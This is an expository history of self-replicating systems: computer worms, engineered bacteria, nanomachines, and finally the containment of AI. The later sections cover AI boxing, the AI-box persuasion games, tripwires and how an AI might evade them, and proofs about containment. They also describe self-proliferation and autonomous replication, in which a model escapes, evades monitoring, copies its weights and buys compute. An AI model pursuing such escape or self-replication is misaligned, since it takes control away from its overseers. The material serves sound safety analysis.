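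Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it so that he could count the infected machines that contacted it, not knowing that this would stop the worm. A common explanation for the check is that WannaCry's creators wanted to detect the artificial networks researchers use to study malware, where every address appears to respond.

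The switch worked because any copy that could reach the address shut down. It could not recover files that the worm had already encrypted, and copies on networks that blocked the address kept spreading. Other people soon released altered versions without the check. Xerox's stop packet was more dependable because the researchers had built it in deliberately and controlled the network. WannaCry's creators gained nothing from leaving a switch that a stranger could find, and defenders can't expect the next worm to have one.

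Conficker's creators, by contrast, wanted to keep sending instructions to their worm after releasing it. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it first used, and infected millions of Windows machines. Each copy generated a new list of web addresses every day (250 in the early versions) and checked them for instructions. The creators needed to register only one of these addresses to send an order to every copy.

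Security companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to stop the worm's creators from sending updates to infected machines. The group worked out in advance which internet addresses the worm would contact, and arranged for them to be registered or blocked before the creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had to seek help from domain registries around the world, and it largely succeeded in blocking updates through these addresses. It could not control a second channel, through which infected machines could pass updates directly to one another.

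Cutting off Conficker's instructions made the infected machines much less useful to its authors, but it did not clean them, and copies could still spread to other vulnerable machines without orders. Hundreds of thousands of computers still carried the worm years later. An operator's loss of contact with a replicator is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed, since the copies may keep spreading without the operator.

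### Weapons that went past their targets

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, specifically targeted centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists and experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no direct connection to the internet, so the worm travelled on USB drives and over local networks.

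Stuxnet's builders took unusual care to limit it. An infected USB drive was supposed to pass the worm to no more than three machines, the worm had an expiry date in June 2012, and the destructive part did nothing unless it found the particular industrial equipment it was built to attack. Even so, Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran but many in other countries.

A limit of three machines per drive doesn't keep R below 1. If every drive infected three machines and each of those infected one further drive, the number of infected drives would triple at every step. One machine could also infect several drives, and the worm had other ways to spread within a local network. To keep R below 1 by counting copies, the builders would have had to limit the total number of copies descended from the first, which is hard to enforce when the copies cannot communicate reliably.

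Stuxnet's builders failed to confine its copies, but their check on the destructive code worked much better. There is no well-established case of Stuxnet wrecking equipment outside Iran. The stray copies still harmed the builders' interests by giving researchers the chance to find and analyze the worm.

NotPetya had no comparable check. In June 2017 its operators, whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file taxes. It spread from the machines that installed the update through the companies' internal networks. Multinationals with an office in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, lost systems in many other countries. Guan and colleagues put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

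Guan and colleagues also write that, so far, patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. NotPetya complicates this claim. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected by an unpatched one on the same network if an administrator's password worked on both. Separating parts of the network, or giving each machine its own administrator password, would have protected such a computer better than the patch did.

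NotPetya also shortened its own outbreak by disabling the machines it spread from. It typically restarted each machine within about an hour of infecting it and left it unusable. However, it moved so quickly inside a network that an hour was often enough for it to spread to other machines.

### Devices nobody patches

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords that many owners had never changed, so it needed no obscure software flaw. Its operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic. That October, such an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, cut off many people in the United States and Europe from Twitter, Netflix and other services.

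Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but another copy could infect it again within minutes if the password stayed the same. Few owners had reason to act, because an infected camera still worked and the infection mostly harmed strangers. Some devices had no practical way to change the password or install an update, and the companies that sold them had little incentive to provide one.

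Mirai's creators could not have ended its spread, because one of them published the source code in September 2016 and other people soon built their own versions. Three Americans pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating and using Mirai, but by then other people were operating many of the worms descended from it.

### The argument over helpful worms

A worm could be written to find and repair vulnerable machines whose owners take weeks to install a patch or never install it. Bontchev considered self-replicating software of this kind long before Code Red. He asked participants in an online forum about viruses why they thought a "beneficial" virus was a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections: six technical, four ethical or legal, and two psychological.

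Bontchev's worries about control, bugs, wasted resources and consent apply to nearly any uninvited replicator. Several of his other objections concern the effects on users. Security software that watches for changes to files cannot distinguish a helpful change from a hostile one, and a false alarm can do as much harm as a real infection because the user spends time looking for a nonexistent problem. One of Bontchev's callers, a lawyer with poor eyesight, relied on a program to enlarge text, and the company that made it refused to help him until he had removed a fairly harmless virus. An attacker can also add something destructive to a helpful virus and use its copying code to spread the result.

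The existing examples did badly against this list. Some viruses removed other viruses, but users found them just as unwelcome, and one ordinary antivirus program could do the job without attaching itself to every file. Another virus encrypted the disks it infected to protect the owner's data. Bontchev observed that it was practical to use only with its automatic spreading switched off, which made it an ordinary encryption program with some extra risks.

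Even a virus that infects programs only with the user's permission could do harm. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that urgently has to run a program to keep a patient alive. If the virus halts that program until someone grants permission to infect it, and nobody is there to respond, the patient could die.

He nevertheless thought a safe design was possible. Its default would be not to spread at all:

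1. An administrator who wants the program publishes an invitation with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.
2. The program proves its own identity with a signature before the machine lets it in.
3. It runs as a separate program, so it does not alter anyone else's files.
4. Signed messages can later update it or tell it to shut down.

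Bontchev's most successful example was already in use at the time. Each time a computer logged in to a company's network, antivirus software on the server checked whether the computer's copy of the software was out of date. If it was, the server offered to copy the new version to the computer, and a user who refused could not use the network. Bontchev counted this as self-replication because the package copied itself from machine to machine, though he accepted that most people would not call it a virus.

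This design answers the objections about control but loses much of the appeal of a repairing worm, because the program can reach only machines whose owners have invited it or whose administrator can require it. The machines that kept Code Red going belonged largely to people who had done nothing to fix them, and they would not have published an invitation either. Once every copy needs permission, there is also little reason to prefer replication to an ordinary update service.

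Welchia, also known as Nachi, was a worm that tried to patch computers without their owners' permission in August 2003. A week earlier, a worm called Blaster had begun to spread through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it found it, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It was set to expire on 1 January 2004.

One objection Bontchev reported is that a non-replicating program could do any job a helpful virus might do. This objection carries less weight in Welchia's case. A patch had been available before Blaster appeared, but many people had not installed it, and Welchia could reach their machines.

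Welchia's outbreak supported the other objections. The worm changed other people's computers without permission and restarted them regardless of what they were doing. Its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic, and it disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and a large internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Better programming could have reduced the traffic, but only by making the worm spread more slowly. To overtake a hostile worm that chooses its targets at random, a helpful one has to search about as intensively, so the network carries traffic from both. Welchia's author could not withdraw it once the trouble started, and its expiry date was more than four months away.

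### Why old worms linger

Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but the worm survived because an infected machine could infect many others before it was restarted. Suppose each infected machine restarts once a day on average. With K at 1.8 per hour, a copy would make about 43 others before it disappeared, as long as clean machines were plentiful. To bring the reproduction number R below 1 by patching, owners would have to patch about 98% of the vulnerable machines. At 64%, the level they reached in August 2001, R would still be about 15, so the worm could keep spreading even after most owners had patched. These numbers are rough, since K varied and providers blocked some of the traffic.

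Competition affected Code Red too. On 4 August 2001 an unrelated worm called Code Red II began using the same flaw, and the original declined. Code Red II stopped spreading on 1 October, as it was programmed to, and the original then returned every month, gaining strength each time. Staniford and colleagues could not explain this growth. Someone later released Code Red II again with a new expiry date, so even an expiry date that works may not stop a worm permanently while people still have its code.

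Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, was harder to block because it spread by email, through web pages and shared folders, and through the back doors that Code Red II had left on infected machines. Closing one route left the others open, and Nimda stayed active for months. But the routes were fixed when its author released the worm, so closing all of them protected a machine from it permanently.

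The main weakness of a worm with fixed code is that it cannot find a new way in when its old ones close. It can spread faster than anyone can respond, but its supply of targets shrinks as people patch or replace their machines. The last few vulnerable machines are the hardest to remove because they tend to be the ones nobody maintains, and people sometimes add new ones by installing old software without its patches. Guan and colleagues built their laboratory worm to test whether an AI model could remove this weakness by devising new attacks as the worm spreads.

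## Replicators outside computers: genes, nanomachines and the law of escape, 1975-2004

Long before anyone wrote a computer worm, English judges had a rule for things that do harm when they escape. In 1860 contractors building a reservoir for John Rylands's mill in Lancashire found disused mine shafts and did not block them properly. The water later burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, so Fletcher could not show that Rylands had been careless.

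The judge Colin Blackburn held Rylands liable anyway. His 1866 judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher* made anyone who keeps "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" liable for the damage, unless the victim was at fault or, perhaps, the escape was caused by an act of God. The House of Lords upheld the judgment in 1868, although Lord Cairns confined the rule to things that would not naturally be on the land.

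An encyclopedia article on *Rylands v. Fletcher* notes that Blackburn compared the water to straying cattle and dangerous animals. Courts already made anyone who kept a wild animal, such as a tiger, pay for any injury it caused, however strong its cage. A dog's owner, by contrast, usually had to pay only if they knew the dog was vicious.

A neighbour cannot inspect the cage or the dam, and would struggle to prove afterwards what went wrong. The keeper chose to take the risk and profits from it. Reasonable care is a weak standard when a carefully built dam can still fail and kill hundreds of people. According to *Transco v Stockport*, a House of Lords judgment of 2003, the judges of the 1860s must have had that danger vividly in mind. A dam above Sheffield had collapsed in 1864, killing about 240 people, and Lord Cairns, then a barrister, had advised on the compensation.

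Compensation works less well when the thing that escapes can multiply. Rylands's reservoir held a little over four million gallons, and water gets shallower as it spreads, so the damage had a limit. An escaped replicator may do more damage every day. Liability gives its keeper a reason to be careful, but a court can act only after the escape, and compensating the first victims doesn't protect later ones.

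### Asilomar and the crippled bacterium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In 1974 he and other leading researchers called for a pause in some of this work, and in February 1975 an international group met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

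In *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead with containment matched to their estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at the start, and researchers could relax them as they learned more. They considered a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

Physical containment keeps the organism inside, using ventilated cabinets, restricted entry and, for the riskiest work, sealed laboratories. Biological containment limits what the organism can do if it escapes. Berg and colleagues recommended bacteria that could not survive in nature, carrying the foreign DNA on vectors (pieces of DNA that a host cell copies) that could grow only in specified hosts. The restriction on vectors mattered because a dying bacterium can pass DNA to a hardier one.

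The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modeled its rules on the conference's recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The first NIH rules, in 1976, graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air. They graded host organisms separately, and a safer host could partly make up for a less secure laboratory.

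The best-known host was χ1776, a strain of *E. coli* that Roy Curtiss developed at the University of Alabama. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall, so researchers added the acid to the culture. Without it, a growing cell weakened its own wall and burst. The human gut does not supply useful amounts of the acid, and it contains bile salts, which also killed the strain.

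For hosts of this grade, the NIH required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to preserve the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size could still leave ten survivors. Any that survived by luck and still need the missing ingredient will soon die out. But if a mutation has removed that need, their reproduction number, R, may be above 1, and then ten survivors are nearly as dangerous as ten thousand. Designers therefore combine several defects. If one cell in 100 million can overcome each of two independent defects, only one in 10¹⁶ can overcome both.

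Later versions are much stronger. In 2015 two American groups reported *E. coli* that depends on an amino acid not found in nature. One group found no survivors among hundreds of billions of cells deprived of it.

The NIH gradually relaxed its rules as experience accumulated, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. Most of the organisms would probably have been harmless outside the laboratory anyway, which weakens that record as evidence for containment. Regulators have also allowed some engineered organisms to reproduce in the open. Maize needs farmers to sow it because its seeds stay on the cob, but engineered oilseed rape has grown wild along American roadsides.

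### Drexler's free-living machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, tiny machines that build things by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a molecular version of von Neumann's constructor. Drexler calculated that if an assembler and its copies each replicated every 1,000 seconds, there would be about 69 billion of them after ten hours, or 36 doublings, and they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. He added that the chemicals they needed would run out long before then.

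A machine that could feed itself from its surroundings would not have this limit. Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could eat many kinds of organic matter, spread through the air like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He also imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones with inedible leaves. People in the field called this the grey goo problem. The general worry was older, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces it to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

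People still disagree about whether such machines could be built. Starting in 2001, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that no mechanical arm could place atoms as precisely as Drexler required, because the arm's own atoms would get in the way and stick to the ones it was moving. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so all estimates of how fast one would spread are theoretical.

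### Joy's contrast between networks and the physical world

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience. He had helped write Berkeley Unix, the family of operating systems that the Morris worm attacked, and had worked on computer networks for 25 years. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted that copying on a network could get out of control, but thought that at worst it "disables a machine or takes down a network or network service". He argued that uncontrolled copying by engineered organisms, nanomachines or robots could do substantial damage in the physical world, and in the worst case destroy the biosphere.

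He also thought that individuals would be able to use these technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas someone with the right knowledge might make a replicator without a large facility. The maker would not need to produce many, since the replicator would copy itself.

Joy did not trust the available defences. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also distrusted liability, citing David Forrest's argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology. In practice, liability might deter developers too little, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

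That left relinquishment, by which Joy meant giving up the most dangerous research and the knowledge that came with it. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It is a poor precedent for verification, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy recognised that checking compliance would be harder for commercial technologies and would require intrusive inspection on an unprecedented scale.

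Joy's contrast between networks and the physical world combines how much harm a replicator does with how hard it is to stop. Later events undercut the part about harm. Slammer disrupted an emergency call centre three years after the essay, and Stuxnet later wrecked industrial machinery. Still, an owner can usually wipe an infected computer and reinstall its software, while an ecosystem cannot be restored from a backup. How hard a replicator is to stop depends on the resources it needs and who controls them, which the replies to Joy addressed more directly.

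### How fast, and how visible

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote the first quantitative reply within weeks. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts from the smallest machine he thought could eat living matter and copy itself. It would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to make a copy, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

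If every part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass of replicators after t seconds is:

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and τ is the copying time, 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things could make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. Setting M to that amount gives t = 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, t is about three hours.

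Nothing could really spread that fast from one place. Freitas calculated how much other limits would slow it down.

| Limit | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | About 2 hours |
| Wind, from one release site | About a month |
| Wind, from a million evenly spaced sites | About 40 minutes |
| Waste heat, if the Earth warms by no more than 4°C | About 20 months |

Wind would therefore slow an accident but not a well-organised attack. Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly what known chemical methods would produce. Replicators that spread quickly would create hot spots that satellites could detect, and those that spread slowly enough to stay cool would give defenders time to find them by sampling soil, sea and air.

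The 20-month estimate looks too long. It is based on the last doubling alone releasing about 5 × 10²³ joules, but by Freitas's own estimate, burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³. With the smaller figure, the same 4°C limit gives roughly four months. The argument also depends on the machines being wasteful. Drexler thought they could in theory give off a thousandth as much waste heat, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. At that level, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines would need.

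Freitas's own "gray dust" scenario is the hardest to reconcile with his conclusion that vigilant monitoring would catch every case early. These machines would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. After 1.85 days they would block 1% of sunlight, about the least that instruments of the time could detect, and after two days they would block all of it, leaving defenders about three and a half hours. The clean-up fleet he proposed would take 24 hours to filter the atmosphere once, though he thought a heavier version could do it in 15 minutes. Better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of the amount needed to block all sunlight, but with a copying time of 2,750 seconds, that would still leave only about 14 hours.

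Freitas thought such machines were extremely unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could eat every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate design. He still called for an immediate moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. He exempted engineered organisms, which the NIH rules already covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation.

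Joy and Freitas disagreed most about whether to stop the research or prepare defences. Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would backfire because it would not stop everyone and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on countermeasures. This objection is strongest if a single group that ignores the ban can build a replicator. If the work needs a large industry, a ban that stops most people could delay the danger for a long time.

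### Machines that cannot live in the wild

Some researchers had meanwhile begun writing design rules. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and revised the resulting guidelines several times. In the 2004 version, the institute cited the NIH rules as evidence that scientists could prepare for a risk and that companies would follow voluntary rules.

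The central rule applies biological containment to machines. A self-replicating machine must have "absolute requirements" that are available only where someone deliberately provides them, so it cannot copy itself in any natural environment. The requirement might be a component, an unusual energy source or a stream of information.

Freitas pointed to the broadcast architecture of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in which the machines depend on information from outside. Unlike von Neumann's machine, which carries its own tape of instructions, Merkle's machines receive each instruction from a central computer as they work, so they stop when the broadcast stops.

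Another Foresight rule forbids machines that can evolve. Their plans must be stored in a code in which any copying error decodes to gibberish, so offspring could not inherit the small changes that von Neumann's scheme allowed. This protects the first rule, since a machine that can't evolve can't gradually lose its need for the special ingredient.

The guidelines had no legal force. Developers scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule, and the institute hoped that insurers would offer discounts to those who complied. It compared the remaining problem of people deliberately building dangerous replicators to that of people writing internet viruses, and suggested a mixture of education, law, safer design and monitoring for both.

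Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. They proposed factories in which tiny machines, fixed in place, make small parts and larger machines join them together. A factory could build a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but only while people supplied power, materials and instructions. According to the Foresight Institute, a machine removed from such a factory would stop working, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

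A runaway replicator would also have to find food, digest it, move around and carry its complete plans, and none of these abilities would make it better at manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that developers could avoid all risk of an accidental runaway. They did not rule out someone building one on purpose, but considered weapons made in ordinary nanofactories a more pressing concern.

### Dependence as the criterion

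Both χ1776 and the factory that builds another factory copy themselves, but that alone does not make them dangerous, because each needs something its makers can withhold. Replication becomes dangerous when it depends on nothing the makers control. This criterion is narrower than Joy's and can apply to replicators of any kind.

| Replicator | What it needs to make another copy | Who can withhold it |
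|---|---|---|
| χ1776 bacterium | An ingredient in its culture | The laboratory |
| Merkle's broadcast machine | Instructions | Whoever runs the transmitter |
| Code Red worm | A vulnerable web server | Each server's owner |
| Drexler's artificial bacterium | Organic matter | Nobody |

Making a replicator depend on something its maker supplies protects people only if that thing is absent outside containment and the replicator cannot find a substitute. The maker must also be willing to cut off the supply, and the protection fails if someone else removes the dependence from the design.

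The last problem is central to a recent warning about mirror life. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from molecules of a particular handedness, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might largely fail to recognise one. It could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists doubted that built-in dependence would be enough to contain it, since anyone who could make a crippled mirror bacterium could probably make a robust one. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. At meetings in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create one but disagreed about which steps towards it to restrict.

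### Whether the internet is a bounded network

Joy treated networks as the safer place for replication, and he was right in one respect, because a worm cannot make the computers it needs. Every copy runs on a machine that somebody bought, that uses electricity and that its owner can switch off. Drexler's artificial bacterium, by contrast, would turn its surroundings into more bacteria.

The internet is much closer to an open world, though, by the criterion of dependence. Code Red needed only vulnerable servers, and nobody could order their hundreds of thousands of owners to act. The Xerox researchers controlled the network their worm ran on, whereas machines on the internet belong to separate owners who have no contact with the worm's maker or with each other.

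A worm cannot grow forever because the internet has a limited number of machines. But no central authority administers those machines, so only their owners can remove the worm. Worms that persisted after their makers wanted them gone show that owners often don't remove them.

Some organisations control services that many machines need. Domain registries helped to cut Conficker off from its instructions, and network operators blocked Slammer's distinctive packets. A replicator whose traffic resembles ordinary business traffic would be much harder to block, because the block would also cut off legitimate users.

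Most worms also depend on going unnoticed, because an owner who finds one has good reason to remove it. A program that could pay for its computers would not have this weakness, because the company renting them out would have a reason to keep it running. This helps explain why later thresholds for AI cover whether a system can acquire money and computing power as well as copy itself.

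## From confining AI to a written threshold, 2002-2024

The earliest proposals for controlling a very capable AI relied on keeping it dependent on its makers. If a program runs on a sealed computer and can only exchange text with its operators, they control everything else it might use. People in the field call this boxing. The debate was mostly about whether the program could talk or trick its way out, and self-copying became a separate concern only years later.

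### The boxed AI

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought an AI could be safely confined because they could refuse to let it out, no matter what it told them. He replied that an AI much smarter than a human would make them want to release it, and he offered to play the AI in a private text chat. His opponent would play the gatekeeper and talk to him for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

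Eliezer Yudkowsky played the confined AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean, for $20, that July. According to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, both let him out. He later played three more games and lost two.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Some rules favoured the AI. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could say that they had produced one, and the gatekeeper had to accept that it worked. The gatekeeper also had to decide alone, without consulting friends or a committee.

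Neither side could reveal what had happened in the chat, so nobody else can examine the arguments. One sceptic quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible*, a later post by Yudkowsky, said he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The rules forbade that, but a real gatekeeper could do it. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right for five games. The games do show that some people who were confident of refusing changed their minds under pressure from an ordinary human.

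*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed a similar design, an Oracle AI that only answers questions. It considered various ways to control an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle can affect the world without a robot arm if people act on its answers. For example, someone who builds a machine it designed carries out its plan, whether or not they understand the design.

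Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, treated boxing at more length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A summary of the chapter on it, published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, separates physical from informational boxing. Physical boxing removes the devices through which an AI could act. Bostrom gives an example of what a designer might overlook: a computer's circuits can generate radio waves, so the box may also need a metal enclosure to block them. Informational boxing restricts what information goes in and out, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers.

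Each restriction also makes the AI less useful. A system that can only answer yes or no is hard to misuse, but it cannot write a program or explain a proof. Its owners therefore have a reason to relax the restrictions, particularly if a competitor's AI has none. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, suggests that boxing may only delay the problem, because someone less careful could build an unrestricted AI while the first one is confined. The guide adds that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could still do enough useful work to improve the situation.

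The guide also quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought the book had neglected the obvious remedy of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would stop an AI on a single computer but not its copies elsewhere, so how well it works depends largely on whether the AI can replicate.

Bostrom also discussed tripwires, which are conditions under which developers shut a project down. One kind detects attempts to escape the box, and another detects suspicious changes inside the AI. A third, the ability tripwire, shuts the AI down if regular tests show it is close to a set level of capability. Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful alongside other methods, but he worried that an advanced AI might evade them and that developers would lose patience with repeated interruptions. In 2023 AI companies adopted something close to the ability tripwire as policy, although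 most of their thresholds required more safeguards instead of a shutdown.

### Can anyone decide whether a program will do harm?

Boxing would restrict an AI's useful work much less if the operators could check each action and block only the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can do this reliably. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

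The proof supposes that a perfect harm checker exists and shows that it would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an action that harms people.
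3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If it answers "harmful", T stops on I. If it answers "harmless", T never stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, this one rules out only a checker that is right about every program.

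To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They call such a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need the impossible harm checker, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

The title suggests more than the proof shows. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that engineers work with particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

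Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended, works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They thought it would be useless for a superintelligence, which would need unrestricted programs and information about the whole world to help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. CSER answered that even an AI better than humans at every ordinary task would not have to run arbitrary programs, because its builders could design it to use only routines whose behaviour they can check.

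CSER's reply rebuts the claim of impossibility, but the industry has mostly not built AI in the way it describes. Developers train a language model instead of writing its rules, and nobody can yet predict its behaviour by inspecting its billions of weights. An agent built on the model often writes new programs and runs them immediately. A developer could forbid that, but the agent would be much less useful. CSER acknowledged that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

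Developers can also get around the theorem more simply, by disconnecting every program from the network or deleting it, without checking whether it is harmful. This would stop many harmless programs, so it does not meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires letting them act. The theorem therefore leaves open whether people can contain a superintelligence, but it shows that they cannot do so perfectly while also allowing everything harmless. This is a mathematical version of the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Bostrom described.

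The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. Watching the program for long enough would show which it does, but this is hopeless in practice because a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, but say that the error rate could at best be made arbitrarily small, never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. One reason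 to share their doubt is that a program able to work out what the checker looks for might evade it, even if the checker rarely fails on typical programs.

### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The conference led to the institute's *AI Principles*, a list of 23. Principle 22 states that systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

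The principle attracted wide support. According to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96* (2023), a resolution that reproduces the list, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed it. But the principle did not specify any measures or who should check them. The biologists of 1975 had gone much further by specifying which types of laboratory and host to use for different types of experiment.

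The word "designed" also limits the principle. It fits a worm, whose author writes the copying code. But a language model acquires abilities during training that its developers did not individually plan. A model that learns to write software and manage servers may be able to set up copies of itself even though nobody designed it to, and someone has to test it to find out.

### From self-proliferation to ARA

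By 2023 language models could write working code and use other software, and researchers began listing the abilities that developers should test for. That May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose influential list included "self-proliferation" alongside others such as deception and cyber-attack.

In their description, a self-proliferating model could break out of its local environment, for example by exploiting a software flaw or manipulating an engineer. It could earn money, legally or through crime, and spend it on cloud computing to run many other AI systems. It might also find ways to evade monitoring or copy out its own code and weights. The description covered both the escape that had worried Yudkowsky and how a program would support itself afterwards.

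ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team (later METR), made the second part its main subject. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for agents' ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and "adapt to novel challenges they encounter in the wild".

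An agent that carries its own large model needs resources because it has to pay for expensive computers or steal access to them. Adaptation would remove the main weakness of worms with fixed code, because an agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) could look for another security flaw when computer owners fix the one it uses, or for another hosting company when the first closes its account.

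ARA does not require self-exfiltration, because someone could release an agent deliberately or build one from an open-weight model. Even a developer with excellent security could therefore publish a model capable of ARA.

### Three ways to word the threshold

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that replaced the P1 to P4 grades for laboratories. A model would move up a level as it became more capable, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards for that level were not ready. The policy also distinguished the risks of deploying a model from containment risks, which come from merely having one. Its examples of containment risks were the theft of a dangerous model and a model escaping during internal use.

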